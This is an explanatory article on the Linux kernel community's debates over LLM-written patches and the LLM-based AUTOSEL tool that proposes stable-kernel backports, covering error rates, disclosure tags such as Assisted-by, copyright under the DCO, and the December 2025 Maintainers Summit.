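# AI-assisted patches and LLM-selected backports in the Linux kernel: the maintainers' debate

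## How patches reach Linux, and how AUTOSEL came to choose backports with LLMs

The Linux kernel is the core of the Linux operating system, the program that sits between a computer's hardware and all other software. Thousands of developers write it in public and coordinate by email. Since 2025 they have argued about two uses of large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude. Some developers use LLMs to write kernel code. Sasha Levin, who maintains the kernel's older, supported versions with Greg Kroah-Hartman, also uses them in his own tool, AUTOSEL, to choose which bug fixes those versions should receive. The developers disagree about who is responsible for what an LLM writes or chooses, and how much checking it needs.

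### The path of a patch

A developer who wants to change the kernel sends a patch, which is a proposed change to the source code with an explanation, to a public mailing list. Other developers comment and often ask for revisions. Each part of the kernel, or subsystem, such as networking or memory management, has a maintainer who decides whether to accept the patch. Maintainers pass accepted patches up to Linus Torvalds, who merges them into the main line of development, called the mainline, and releases new kernel versions from it. Each merged patch becomes a commit, an entry in the project's permanent history.

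A patch's description ends with tags, standard lines that stay in the commit history. By adding the tag Signed-off-by, a person certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO), a short statement about the right to contribute the code. The developer Laurent Pinchart quoted it from the kernel's documentation in a comment on Corbet's *Supporting kernel development with large language models* (2025), an article on the news site LWN. The signer certifies that they created the code, at least in part, and have the right to submit it under the file's open-source licence, that it builds on earlier work whose licence, to the best of their knowledge, allows this, or that they are passing on, unmodified, what someone else has already certified. The DCO covers the code's origin and not its quality, so a maintainer can truthfully sign a patch that crashes the machine.

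Most users run stable kernels, which are released versions that still receive fixes, some of them for years. These fixes are backports, or copies of mainline commits. Normally the author or maintainer requests a backport by adding a "Cc: stable" line to the commit's tags, and the stable maintainers then pick up the commit and evaluate it. *ChangeLog 7.0.7* (2026) shows this process for a network-driver fix, which has the "Cc: stable" line followed by sign-offs from Sam Edwards, who submitted the fix, from the networking maintainer Paolo Abeni, and from Levin and Kroah-Hartman.

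The mark is unreliable because people forget it or do not know whether their patch qualifies. *Machine learning and stable kernels* (Edge, 2018) reports Levin's estimate that only half of the patches that fix bugs carried it. Reading every commit was also impractical. Levin estimated that at a minute and a half each, the 14,000 commits in a release would take 350 hours to review, and he limited himself to an hour of review at a time.

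### The first AUTOSEL and the complaints of 2023

Levin's answer was AUTOSEL, which searches the mainline for commits that belong in stable kernels but that nobody marked for them. Levin (2017) described early experiments with a neural network, a program that learns from examples how much weight to give each feature of its input. The experiments built on computer scientist Julia Lawall's research into recognising commits that fix bugs, and Levin and Lawall presented the work together in 2018.

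The network's main input recorded which of the 10,000 most common words in commit messages appeared in a given commit's message. Levin added measurements of the code change, the names of the people involved and the files they had touched. He trained the network on the commits from version 3.0 to version 4.16, labeling each by whether it had ended up in a stable kernel. Levin acknowledged that this method labeled overlooked fixes as non-fixes, although the tool was built to find such fixes. It still narrowed 14,000 commits to about 1,000, and by September 2018 more than 3,000 of the commits it found had gone into stable kernels.

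Levin (2023) later called the design "pretty stupid" on the kernel mailing list, and said the score it gave a commit depended mostly on how the author happened to write.

He wrote that during a long quarrel. In February 2023 Eric Biggers, a kernel developer, publicly detailed what had gone wrong with one bad backport. AUTOSEL had selected the commit four days after it entered the mainline, and it reached users of all the long-term kernels after twelve days. Nothing indicated that it fixed a bug. It shipped even though someone had replied to the proposal that the commit was broken, another thread had already reported the damage, and a fix was pending.

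Levin (2023), in *Re: AUTOSEL process*, defended the seven-day review period, writing that developers had agreed some years before that it gave people enough time to look at an AUTOSEL proposal. A proposal that nobody answered could therefore go into the stable kernels. Biggers objected that the seven days ran until the release, so a maintainer back from a week's holiday might find that a commit they would have rejected was already on users' machines. Levin did not dispute this, but asked what would count as "enough" and for data instead of anecdotes.

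He counted 604 commits in the 5.15 stable series that had caused regressions users could notice, meaning new faults in something that used to work. They were 170 of the 3,676 commits with a stable mark (4.62%) and 434 of the 10,553 without one (4.11%). By this count, the unmarked commits, which included AUTOSEL's, were no more likely to cause such regressions than those developers had asked to have backported.

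Biggers (2023) argued convincingly that the figures showed the opposite. Nearly every marked commit is a fix, while many AUTOSEL picks fix nothing, so an equal rate of regressions per commit means more regressions per fix for AUTOSEL. The count also probably missed a failure that Biggers thought might be AUTOSEL's most common. Developers often split a change into a series of patches that depend on one another, and AUTOSEL would pick the second patch without the first. Levin's script found regressions through the tags on later repairs, and repairs for a missing patch usually lack the tag. The unmarked group also mixed AUTOSEL's picks with commits that users had requested after long use in the mainline. Those commits should be safer than average, so an equal rate for the whole group suggested that the rate for AUTOSEL's picks was higher.

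Pavel Machek wrote that stable kernels would be more useful without AUTOSEL, but hardly anyone else wanted it gone. Biggers called it "absolutely needed" to catch security fixes that nobody had marked. Biggers wanted fewer, more certain picks, a longer wait, and routine checks of whether a fix for each commit already existed and whether the commit needed earlier patches from its series. Matthew Wilcox, another kernel developer, agreed with Biggers that the kernel needed AUTOSEL and that it needed to be better, in a message that Levin (2023) quoted in reply.

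### The rewrite of May 2025

On 5 May 2025, Levin (2025) announced a complete rewrite of AUTOSEL around LLMs and published the code. He explained the method in a talk that June, which Corbet reported on.

AUTOSEL starts with an embedding of every commit in the kernel's history. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings have lists that are close together. When a new commit arrives, AUTOSEL computes its embedding and retrieves the old commits nearest to it. These serve as precedents because the history shows which of them the stable maintainers backported. AUTOSEL gives several LLMs the precedents and the new commit's message and code, and each model returns a verdict on whether to backport the commit. Levin named models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia. If enough verdicts favour a backport, AUTOSEL sends the commit to the mailing list as a proposal.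 An LLM also writes an explanation of the choice. The author and the maintainers can then object, and the stable maintainers decide.

Comparing meanings instead of counting words directly addresses the fault that Levin admitted in 2023. If two authors describe the same kind of bug in different words, their commits should still be treated as similar.

Levin justified the tool by pointing to the workload. The 5.10 series alone had received over 31,000 commits since its first release. Keeping up meant reviewing about 100 patches every day, of which perhaps five or ten were suitable for backporting. When audience member Tim Bird asked whether people might come to trust the output too much, Levin answered that LLMs can be wrong, but humans often are too.

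Willy Tarreau, who once maintained the 3.10 stable kernel, supported him in a comment on Corbet's article. Tarreau had reviewed some 6,000 patches in one weekend and remembered answering yes or no mechanically by the end. He had built a similar selector for HAProxy, a networking program, and found that it matched his own choices in 98 to 99% of cases. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because HAProxy is a smaller project and a reviewer who can see the selector's output while deciding is not an independent check on it.

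Levin's group also adapted AUTOSEL's approach to identify security fixes. A CVE number identifies an entry in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. The kernel project began assigning its own in early 2024, so someone has to review the commits and decide which ones fix vulnerabilities. People with the skill to do that can easily find more rewarding work, so the human process ran late, missed real vulnerabilities and sometimes flagged harmless bugs. The CVE selector shares much of AUTOSEL's infrastructure but uses earlier vulnerability fixes as its precedents. The team also had LLMs rewrite its scripts in Rust, a programming language its members were not very proficient in.

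### Why a good selector makes so many bad proposals

The first complaint came within a day, on 6 May 2025. Jakub Kicinski, a maintainer of the networking code, replied to the announcement, writing that the latest batch seemed much worse than the one before: "Easily 50% of false positives." He called this a very subjective feeling and asked to hear more about the "extensive test coverage and validation" that Levin had advertised. Levin gave no figures and asked which batch he meant; it was the big one from that Monday.

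Half sounds like the record of a coin toss. It need not be, because suitable commits are rare. Take an illustrative day with 100 commits, 8 of them suitable, and a selector that finds 90% of the suitable ones and wrongly picks only 10% of the rest:

- right proposals: 0.90 × 8 ≈ 7
- wrong proposals: 0.10 × 92 ≈ 9

The selector has classified about nine in ten commits correctly, but maintainers see only the commits it sends out, and more than half of those were selected wrongly.

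The same arithmetic makes the 2018 test results less impressive. Lawall's group had measured Levin's network at about 85% precision (the share of its picks that were in stable kernels) and 80% recall (the share of stable commits that it found), but on a test set with roughly equal numbers of stable and other commits. If the network made errors at the same rates on the illustrative day, it would propose about 6 suitable commits and 13 unsuitable ones. Some of those 13 might be fixes that the stable kernels had missed, so the network's real precision was probably a little higher than these numbers suggest.

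Because suitable commits are rare, Kicinski's 50% figure doesn't prove that the tool is broken, and better models alone may not satisfy maintainers. In the example, wrong picks would have to fall from 10% of unsuitable commits to below 1% before nine in ten proposals were right. But the rewrite may still be at fault, because part of Kicinski's point was that the new batch was worse than the old ones, and the rarity of suitable commits can't explain that.

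It also explains why careful maintainers had the most reason to complain. Where people mark their own fixes properly, few suitable commits remain for AUTOSEL to find, and nearly everything it proposes will be wrong. Lorenzo Stoakes, who works on memory management, made a similar point in May 2025. Kroah-Hartman, posting as gregkh on the kernel developers' social network, had advertised the new AUTOSEL as a way to find patches that developers and maintainers "forgot to tag". Stoakes replied that "perhaps forgot" would be fairer, since all the picks from his own series had been pointless. He added that he was talking about only one series, and that he hadn't objected to the picks because they were harmless.

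Kroah-Hartman defended AUTOSEL by saying that it exists because many subsystems don't mark any fixes for backporting. Maintainers who do mark their fixes can ask Levin to add their files and directories to a list that the tool ignores, and many have. Stoakes would have preferred to put pressure on the maintainers who neglect to mark theirs. The opt-out is sensible because it excludes the subsystems where the tool has least to find, but it leaves the work of opting out to maintainers who were already marking their fixes properly. It also didn't help Stoakes, whose series touched a subsystem that he did not run.

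### An explanation that nobody had read

At first only the person who ran AUTOSEL could see its explanations. Kicinski suggested including them in the proposal emails, below the line of dashes that separates a patch's description from notes to its readers, and Levin did so. Git, the program that stores the kernel's history, discards these notes, so reviewers see the explanations but they don't become part of that history.

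In July 2025 one of these texts reached Eric Biederman, a long-standing kernel developer. The patch addressed a problem where computers with AMD graphics cards could fail to go to sleep when short of memory. Biederman (2025) wrote that an impersonator must have got into Levin's account. He called the justification "clearly wrong" and said that it mangled the links to the original bug reports and read as if an impatient human had written it. He asked for machine-written text to be clearly marked.

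Levin agreed to put "LLM Analysis:" in front of such text. He also said he had not read this explanation. He mostly used the tool's output as a yes-or-no signal and read the explanation only when he could not see why the tool had picked a patch. He conceded that this explanation was flawed but said the patch clearly fixed a problem, and he asked whether Biederman objected to the patch itself.

Biederman objected to the backport. The change was small but not obviously correct, and he saw no sign that anyone had tested it with kexec, the mechanism by which a running kernel starts another one. He thought a change like that should spend perhaps a full release in the mainline first. Levin had assured him that people review and test every patch by hand before it enters a stable kernel, as they had throughout AUTOSEL's eight years. Biederman believed that some of the testing took place but doubted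 most of the reviewing. He suspected that recipients glance at many proposals and let them pass because they do not understand them. The process looked to him like "an effort to get someone else to do necessary thinking".

On the narrow question, Levin had a point, since a patch can be correct even when its machine-written explanation is wrong. But the explanation was meant to help reviewers judge the proposal, and the sender had not checked it. The sender and the reviewers could each assume that the other was reading it.

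Levin added Biederman to the list of people AUTOSEL skips. This did not fully solve the problem, because the filter checks a patch's author and Signed-off-by tags, and Biederman had neither written nor signed off on the AMD patch. He had received the email because the patch affected his area of the kernel.

### AUTOSEL in 2026

By March 2026 Levin's proposals carried a blunter label, "LLM Generated explanations, may be completely bogus", which repeats a phrase from his reply to Biederman.

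The explanations have grown much longer. In a batch of 20 April 2026, Levin (2026) proposed a fix to the ring buffer, the area of memory where the kernel's tracing tools record events. The analysis below it has nine phases. The model analysed the commit message, traced the faulty lines back to 2016 with Git, looked for objections on the mailing list, checked that several stable kernels contained the same code, and weighed a possible crash against the risk of the change. It also listed the case against a backport, including the lack of any user report in ten years, and ended with "YES". Two of the steps, a search for patches that the fix depends on and a search for related fixes, are close to the checks Biggers asked for in 2023.

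They do not always work. In another thread from the same day, AUTOSEL proposed a change to the support code for a network switch. The machine-written text began with a statement that it now had all the information needed. Fifteen minutes later the patch's author, Daniel Golle, replied that it should not go in because it made sense only with a feature added by a different commit, which was the missing-prerequisite error again. Levin (2026) dropped the patch on 21 May, a month after the objection, so the wait in this case was well over seven days. A third proposal went out with an error message in place of the explanation. That patch looks like a genuine fix, and its description justifies it well enough, but evidently an email could be sent without anyone noticing that the analysis had failed.

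Nobody seems to have published an error rate for the LLM version, or even repeated Levin's rough count of 2023. Doing so from the commit history alone would be awkward, because the April proposals carry Levin's Signed-off-by like any other backport. The only signs that a machine helped choose them are the word AUTOSEL in the email's subject line and the text below the dashes, and neither survives in the finished commit. Levin's workload figures are probably out of date too. Torvalds (2026) wrote in *Linux 7.4-rc2* in November that the first test version of the coming release had been the largest ever, and that AI-driven fixes accounted for much of what was arriving.

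The April thread gives some idea of how much checking happens on the mailing list. Levin's scripts sent the first 190 or so proposals within about four minutes, and four of them drew a public reply. Some recipients will have read a proposal and agreed without replying, and others will have deleted it unread, but the thread doesn't show which. For the proposals that drew no reply, the remaining check is the manual review that Levin described to Biederman.

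## The unlabelled patch and the dispute over disclosure, summer 2025

In the June 2025 talk where he explained AUTOSEL, Levin also described using LLMs to write kernel code. His example was a patch in Linux 6.15 under his own name. Corbet reported that an LLM had written the entire patch, including the description, and that Levin had reviewed and tested it. An LLM had also written a script for looking up ambiguous commit numbers, which was added to the kernel in version 6.16. Levin had not mentioned the LLM when he submitted the 6.15 patch, and the maintainer who accepted it found out from Corbet's article.

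### What the patch changed, and what it lost

The patch tidied the kernel's tracing code, which looked up events by type number in a hash table with 128 slots. The old code chose the slot using the last seven binary digits of the number, which equal the remainder after dividing by 128, so event 300 went into slot 44.

Levin, in *[PATCH] tracing*, replaced this hand-built table with the kernel's standard one, defined in hashtable.h. The standard table takes its size in bits, so the constant 128 had to become 7, since 2^7 = 128. Leaving it at 128 would have meant a table with 2^128 slots. The standard code also calculates the slot itself, so the old calculation was no longer needed. In the talk, Levin cited both details as evidence that the LLM's code was correct and efficient. He thought LLMs excelled at small, well-defined tasks like this one but could not write a new device driver.

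Steven Rostedt, who maintains the tracing code, had seen little to worry about when he queued Levin's *[for-next][PATCH 05/10] tracing* in March. He called it "mostly a clean up", and his only request concerned a conflict with other pending changes.

On the day Corbet's article appeared, a reader posting as adobriyan noticed that the new table lacked the old one's `__read_mostly` annotation, which places data in memory next to other data that the kernel often reads and seldom changes. The kernel offers a variant of the standard table that keeps the annotation, but the LLM had not used it. Another reader, comex, pointed out that the annotation affects only speed, that it hardly matters for a table this large, and that newer kernel guidelines advise using it sparingly. Still, the description did not mention the removal, so it was almost certainly an accident.

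Rostedt replied under the article that he had missed the mistake because he thought Levin had written the patch and would not have removed such a thing without mentioning it. He had thought the patch looked like the output of a script and had meant to ask about it. He said he would have trusted the patch less and caught the mistake if he had known that Levin had not written it. Levin, who wrote hashtable.h, had also missed the mistake.

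Rostedt's trust was less well founded than it sounds. Levin (2012), in *[PATCH 15/15] tracing output*, had proposed the same conversion more than twelve years earlier, before LLMs could write kernel code. That patch is nearly identical and also drops `__read_mostly` without mentioning it. Rostedt approved it at the time, though it evidently never reached the mainline. The lost annotation is therefore poor evidence that LLMs make mistakes a person would not. The model may have learned the conversion from public copies of the old patch, but the change is mechanical enough that the model need not have seen them.

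Rostedt called the annotation a "red herring" and said the real issue was transparency. Levin had wondered whether tool-generated patches should have a tag, then asked why anyone should start now, after a decade of patches made with checkpatch, a script that checks coding style, and Coccinelle, a program that applies the same rewrite across many files. Rostedt replied, persuasively, that people who send such patches already name the tool in the description, and that he also includes the script he gave Coccinelle so that others can check it. By that custom, Levin should have mentioned the LLM.

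### Two proposals and a third tag

On 24 July the developer David Alan Gilbert (2025), in *[RFC PATCH] docs* proposed turning the custom into a rule. If an automated tool had generated a substantial part of a patch, whether code or text, the submitter would have to add a tag such as "Generated-by: Example Tool 2.3" and include the prompt where possible. The rule would cover Coccinelle as well as LLMs. Gilbert deliberately took no position on whether using LLMs was a good idea.

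Coding assistants look for instruction files in the project they are working on. Levin (2025), in *[RFC 0/2] Add AI coding assistant configuration to Linux kernel*, proposed adding such files for seven assistants, including Claude, GitHub Copilot and Cursor, all linked to one document of kernel rules. An assistant would have to identify itself with Co-developed-by, an existing tag for a patch's additional authors, and could not add Signed-off-by, because only a person can certify the DCO. As a demonstration, Levin had Claude correct "dont" to "don't" in a documentation file, and Claude produced a finished commit with the Co-developed-by tag.

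But Co-developed-by normally requires a sign-off from the co-developer. Within a week, Levin (2025), in *[PATCH] mm/userfaultfd*, used the tag to credit Claude on a real fix to the memory-management code. Andrew Morton, who handles patches for that subsystem, asked where Claude's Signed-off-by was. He wanted a new tag and, at least until everyone was used to the idea, a paragraph in the description on how the AI had helped. David Hildenbrand, another memory-management developer, suggested Assisted-by, which the Avocado project seemed to use already. The name implies help rather than authorship, so nobody would look for a missing sign-off.

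On 9 August Levin, in *[PATCH v2 0/2] Add unified configuration for coding agents*, switched to the Assisted-by tag. The fix that had started the exchange still carried the old tag. Morton, who had to decide how to handle it, wrote on 20 August that for now they could "welcome Claude to the kernel development team". Levin offered to resend the fix with the new tag.

### Rules for people before rules for tools

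Levin's first draft went out on a Friday. That Sunday, Levin (2025), in *[PATCH 0/4] Add agent coding assistant configuration to Linux kernel*, submitted an expanded version for merging. Vlastimil Babka told Levin the next morning that this was premature, because the kernel had no policy on LLMs for people to follow. He said merging the files would suggest that the project officially accepted LLM-written patches and that developers could leave the rules to the configuration. He also noted that the series included no instruction for the human to check that the assistant had added the tag.

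Stoakes agreed about the order and was more worried about appearances. He told Levin that the press would report the change as "Linux kernel welcomes AI patches", and that files for named commercial products might look like an endorsement. He wanted an official policy, discussed first at the Maintainers Summit that December. Kroah-Hartman replied in the thread on Levin's series that a summit discussion seemed reasonable and that Rostedt was already drafting something. Kroah-Hartman was less concerned about endorsement, since the kernel already included files such as .editorconfig. That comparison is weak, because .editorconfig is a format that many editors read, not one company's product. He also thought good documentation should be all an assistant needed, which would make most of the series unnecessary.

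Levin told Stoakes that the series did not create a policy but tried to apply his own understanding of the existing rules to LLMs. *On the use of LLM assistants for kernel development* (Corbet, 2025) quoted his view that the kernel already accepted machine-written contributions on the same terms as any others. This fairly described a project with no rule against them, but it did not address Babka's objection, which was about what the human must do. In the same thread, Levin joked that he would not trust an LLM with more than mechanical changes or writing tests. If so, instructions addressed to the LLM could hardly be the main safeguard.

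The kernel could also have banned AI-assisted patches. QEMU, a program that emulates computers, essentially had a ban, and Hildenbrand recommended its policy as a reference while calling it "probably a bit too strict". Kees Cook, who was already using Claude on his own kernel patches, said a ban would be "not useful, realistic, nor enforceable". Mark Brown worried that people would use the tools silently whatever the policy was, so he thought it better to encourage openness and let reviewers take it into account. The 6.15 patch supports both of them, because it suggests that a ban would have been hard to enforce: an experienced maintainer suspected a script but did not learn for three months that an LLM was involved.

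A duty to disclose has the same weakness, because it also depends on what submitters choose to reveal. Brown's approach works only if submitters lose little by being honest. In the thread on Levin's series, Stoakes wrote that any policy should leave maintainers free to refuse LLM-written patches. That is reasonable, since they have to maintain the code, but every maintainer who refuses such patches gives submitters a reason not to disclose.

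### Who needs to know, and for how long

Most participants agreed that a reviewer should know when an LLM had written a patch, but they disagreed about whether the kernel's history should keep that information. Rostedt complained that he would have reviewed the 6.15 patch differently if he had known an LLM wrote it. A note anywhere in the email would have fixed that, so a permanent tag needs a further justification.

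Konstantin Ryabitsev, who looks after the kernel's mailing-list systems, wanted the information in the cover letter, the introductory email of a series of patches. He told Gilbert that the kernel had accepted automatically formatted code and generated tests for years without requiring a label. He added that a tool's name reveals little about how someone used it, which the submitter could explain in a cover letter. Pinchart replied that the patches in one series are often produced in different ways, so a description of each is more useful. He looks for different mistakes in a Coccinelle patch than in a handwritten one.

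Kicinski suggested to Levin that the tag should go below the line of dashes, among the notes that Git discards. He said that after the review, naming the model was "just free advertising". Rostedt asked how that differed from developers using their employers' email addresses, and pointed out that his own sign-off includes the word Google. Kicinski said advertising was not his main point. He argued that the information had no proven use, and that anyone who needed it could follow the link from a commit to the original email. Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH RFC] coding-assistants*, took up the advertising complaint again a year later.

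Rostedt wanted the tag to help trace bugs. If several developers used the same model and their patches contained the same kind of mistake, someone could search the history for everything else that model had helped to write. Cook at first sided with Ryabitsev and asked what automation would ever use such a tag, but a day later he was arguing for it. He had once had to find every commit by a particular set of authors for security audits, and he did not want to dig through mailing-list archives to do the same for an AI tool.

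Dan Williams of Intel was not persuaded. He wrote that the author signs the DCO and is responsible for finding out what went wrong, and that developers had debugged faulty tools before without recording versions in the history. He added that people adapt and prompt the same model so differently that knowing its name might not explain much. Rostedt answered that he was trying to find a faulty tool, not to shift blame away from the developer. Levin, too, wanted to rule out the excuse "it wasn't me, it was the AI".

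Cook's audit is the best argument for a permanent tag, because it was a search that someone actually had to do. The archives would contain the same information, but searching them would take longer. Neither the tag nor the archives would help with patches like Levin's, where the submitter had disclosed nothing, so no one could be sure that a search had found all of a model's work. In early August, Corbet judged that most participants favoured recording the tool in the patch itself.

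### Autocomplete, compiler warnings and algorithms

Levin doubted that anyone could define which uses of a tool to disclose, and he tested Gilbert's rule with examples. He asked whether a compiler, which translates source code into a runnable program, deserved a tag for warning about an error that would have become a security hole. Gilbert said he was mostly interested in tools that write code, and the compiler had only found a problem. Levin then brought up clippy, a checker for the Rust language that prints a corrected version of the faulty line and can apply it automatically. Gilbert tried dividing tools into three levels: those that report a problem, those that suggest a fix, and those that write code from more abstract instructions. He was not sure where clippy's automatic fix belonged. Finally, Levin described typing a comment and the start of a definition, then having GitHub Copilot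 complete the line. Gilbert replied that he didn't know either.

Rostedt's test was whether the tool had come up with an algorithm that the developer would not have thought of. He credits Donald Knuth when he takes an algorithm from one of Knuth's books, and thought an AI should get the same treatment. Under this test, completing a variable name or fixing a formatting warning needs no disclosure, but a new sorting method from an LLM does. The test would have missed the 6.15 patch that started the argument, because replacing one hash table with another involves no new algorithm. But Rostedt also thought submitters should disclose the AI if it did most of the work, even when the work was trivial. That condition covers the 6.15 patch and also Levin's corrected apostrophe, which Mauro Carvalho Chehab considered no different from the work of a spellchecker.

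It is also hard to measure whether an LLM wrote "most of" a patch. In the thread on Levin's series, Cook estimated that an LLM had written about 70% of the characters in two of his test patches, but he had then gone through them test by test. For a driver fix he put the figure at 100%, though he had guided the model's examination of the problem and corrected its style. He was unsure whether the AI had written the whole patch ("Maybe, maybe not").

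Levin proposed recording every tool used, so that nobody would have to judge what counted as substantial. His example listed the versions of the compiler, the checking tools and Claude Code after the sign-off, and scripts could fill in the list automatically. The list might also explain why an author had not seen a warning that a newer compiler gives. However, a reviewer would learn from it only that the author had used an LLM at some point, not whether the LLM had fixed a comment or written the patch. Rostedt's second condition is vaguer but more useful. It doesn't settle cases like the Copilot line, but maintainers were never upset about those.

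### Cheap to write, expensive to review

Hildenbrand was less worried about experts like Levin than about people who could not have written their patches themselves. He told Levin that he had no time to "talk to an AI chatbot through mail", with a submitter pasting his questions into the chatbot. He feared a new way to "DoS kernel maintainers with AI slop", a reference to denial-of-service attacks, which flood a server with requests until it can no longer function.

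The comparison fits because the effort is so unequal. With an LLM, someone who does not know the kernel can produce a plausible patch in minutes, but the maintainer still has to work out whether it is correct, and the LLM does not make that quicker. Before, the effort of writing a patch limited how many patches such people sent, and a few questions would either teach the author something or show that they did not know enough. If a chatbot supplies the answers, the questions do neither, and the exchange can continue for as long as the maintainer keeps replying.

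Al Viro, another long-standing developer, pointed out that people had for years been sending machine-generated patches they did not understand. He called LLMs "a force multiplier" for such people. He wanted every patch, whatever its origin, to have somebody behind it who could answer detailed questions about it. Rostedt suggested documenting that a sign-off also means the submitter understands the code and can fix it, which would go well beyond the DCO. Levin agreed that responsibility lay with the human, since "AI doesn't send patches on its own".

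This settles who is responsible but does little about the workload. Corbet doubted that writing the requirement down would slow anyone, because maintainers had long received patches from people who clearly did not understand them. Disclosure would help a little more. Tarreau, commenting on Corbet's article, thought a label could help reviewers decide to skip a patch that looked like junk, or to spend less time explaining its faults to someone who would not understand. He also expected well-trained LLMs to catch common mistakes before the first review, saving some rounds of revision. Both benefits depend on submitters labelling their patches or checking them carefully, and Hildenbrand was complaining about people who did neither.

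Hildenbrand thought it contradictory to complain about overloaded maintainers and then encourage people to send more patches. Corbet wrote that a tenfold increase in low-quality patches would not be surprising, judging by what had happened elsewhere. Kroah-Hartman said the increase had already begun, though Corbet's account includes no figures.

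## The Maintainers Summit of December 2025 and the written rule

The first draft of a general rule came from the kernel's Technical Advisory Board, developers who advise the non-profit Linux Foundation, which supports the project. Rostedt had raised the subject there after learning from LWN that an LLM had written the 6.15 patch. Levin, who was also on the board, agreed that he should have been more open about it. On 5 November 2025 Dave Hansen posted the text that the board's members had written together in *[PATCH] [v2] Documentation*.

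### A draft that treated LLMs like older tools

Under the draft, submitters would disclose any tool that had created a meaningful amount of a contribution, the input to the tool, and the parts of the contribution it had affected. Hansen presented this as what the kernel community already expected. Rostedt described the aim as "transparency, not acceptance". Any new rules on accepting AI-written code would have to wait for the Maintainers Summit in December.

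On 10 November Torvalds replied that the rule should not treat AI as "anything special at all". Kernel developers already mention when they use sed, a program that replaces text automatically, to make a change, and they often include the command. He thought they should treat prompts the same way. When Mike Rapoport objected that AI could also generate code from scratch and in bulk, Torvalds called this a change "in degree, not in any fundamentals". Leemhuis (2025), in *Linux*, noted that Torvalds was stricter than the draft in one respect, because he also wanted developers to document the simple find-and-replace tools that the draft exempted.

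The comparison with sed works for disclosure but not for review. A reviewer can rerun a sed command and get the same patch, so most of the review is checking the command. An LLM may produce different code each time it is given the same prompt, so the reviewer still has to read every line.

Stoakes complained that the board had neither told the people who had argued about this all summer nor waited for the summit. Corbet answered that the summit needed something to start from. Stoakes also wanted a plain statement that the kernel would not accept patches their submitters did not understand. Hansen replied that this was true of all patches, but offered to add that contributors must understand and be able to defend what they submit.

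The developer NeilBrown objected to a list of possible responses from maintainers, which included rejecting a tool-generated patch outright. He wrote that if he expected such a rejection, he might be "tempted towards less transparency". Hansen conceded that the list might have this effect on unscrupulous people. He still thought that a maintainer must be able to keep a particular tool out of a subsystem, and that Torvalds could step in if a maintainer refused too much.

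### What the maintainers agreed on

On 7 December, three days before the summit, Levin summarised the state of the debate on the mailing lists. He opened the session in Tokyo with the points of agreement, which LWN reported in *Leading items* (2025). Developers agreed that a human is accountable for every patch, whether or not an LLM helped write it, and that patches produced with no human involvement are unwelcome. They also agreed that maintainers may accept or refuse machine-generated contributions as they see fit, and that submitters should disclose their tools in some way. They had not settled the legal risk, the unequal effort of generating and reviewing patches, the range of tools a rule should cover, or the form of disclosure.

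Torvalds thought the group was worrying too much about LLM-written code, since there was hardly any in the kernel yet and the problems were hypothetical. When Christian Brauner asked who used LLMs for coding, about four people raised their hands. About 30 leading developers are invited to the summit, so this suggests that few senior maintainers were using LLMs that way. It is weak evidence of what the inexperienced submitters Hildenbrand had worried about in the summer were doing. Stoakes, who had pressed the concern about such submitters hardest, was not invited.

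### Who can certify code from an LLM?

The legal worry is that an LLM may reproduce code whose owner has not licensed it for the kernel. In August, as Corbet reported, Levin had said that the kernel was already implicitly following the Linux Foundation's *Guidance Regarding Use of Generative AI Tools for Open Source Software Development*. Under that guidance, the AI tool's terms of use must not restrict its output in ways that conflict with the project's licence. If the output includes other people's copyrighted material, the contributor should confirm that they have permission to use it, and should pass on the owner's name and licence terms.

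The developer Michal Hocko called this "quite vague" and asked how maintainers could know whether a submitter had met the conditions. Levin answered that submitters vouch for that with their Signed-off-by tag. Corbet doubted that submitters could judge this any better than maintainers could. A developer can read an LLM tool's terms of use but does not see where the code it generates came from. Some tools flag or suppress output that resembles existing code, but this helps only when the tool has the original for comparison.

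Kroah-Hartman had once been much stricter. In a post as gregkh, he refused all AI output unless someone could prove that the tool's training data was compatible with the kernel's licence, version 2 of the GPL. That excluded everything from ChatGPT. He added that the DCO already covered the matter, and that people did not seem to understand where the tools got their information. The post is undated, but the timestamp in its identifier is 30 October 2023. That date fits a reply about "unfortunate events" one or two years earlier, probably the 2021 scandal over deliberately flawed patches from University of Minnesota researchers.

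In Tokyo he again said that the DCO should cover the legal side, this time in response to Rostedt's concern that LLM-written code might bring new legal problems. He now saw the DCO as a reason not to worry about such code, though in 2023 he had cited it as his reason for rejecting it. LWN's account of the session includes no explanation for the change.

Torvalds had argued in November that AI-generated code needed no special treatment. When H. Peter Anvin gave copyright as the main reason for treating it differently, Torvalds answered that copyright is an issue for all code. He pointed out that the kernel contains several million lines of definitions for AMD's graphics chips, which a program must have generated from hardware descriptions, and that the project had asked only for the usual sign-off. But AMD presumably owns those descriptions, so it knows what its program drew on and can sign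 for the result, whereas someone who uses an LLM usually doesn't know what the model drew on.

Rostedt agreed in Tokyo that the submitter was responsible, but he wondered what would happen if, years after the kernel had accepted a model's code, a court ruled that the model violated copyright. The developers would then face a large cleanup. Theodore Ts'o replied that similar problems exist without LLMs, because developers can send in patches without their employer's approval and so without the right to submit them. This had almost never come up. Jiri Kosina answered that LLMs make code so easy to produce that the problem could grow. Dave Airlie, who maintains the graphics code, thought any copyrighted code in an LLM's patch would probably come from the kernel itself.

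Ts'o's comparison is reassuring about any single patch. But an employer's claim would affect one developer's work, while a ruling against a popular model could affect every patch made with it. Airlie is probably right about small fixes, and copying from the kernel into the kernel rarely causes a licensing problem. A large new driver is riskier, because its closest precedents may be in other projects.

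Whether a submitter can truthfully sign the DCO depends on the patch. They cannot treat the LLM as a previous contributor who has already certified the code, because only people can certify it. They can claim to have created the code in part if they substantially reworked it, as Cook did with his tests, but hardly if they typed one sentence and submitted the output. Otherwise they must rely on the clause about earlier work and vouch for its licence to the best of their knowledge.

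This is an honest statement for Levin's hash-table patch, because the patch uses the kernel's own functions and closely resembles his 2012 patch. But someone submitting several hundred lines of unfamiliar code may know of no conflict only because they know nothing about where the code came from. They can sign in good faith, but their signature is then poor evidence that nobody else has a claim to the code. It gives the maintainers someone to hold responsible, but it would not spare them Rostedt's cleanup.

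Other projects facing the same uncertainty have been more cautious. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), the Linux distribution Gentoo banned AI-generated contributions in 2024, partly because of copyright. NetBSD, another operating system, accepts LLM-generated code only with written approval from its core developers.

### LLMs as reviewers

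Torvalds wanted to discuss how kernel developers were already using LLMs, such as for selecting backports, identifying vulnerabilities and, above all, reviewing patches. He said Morton had recently shown him a "stunning" machine review that contained all of Torvalds's own complaints about a patch and a few more.

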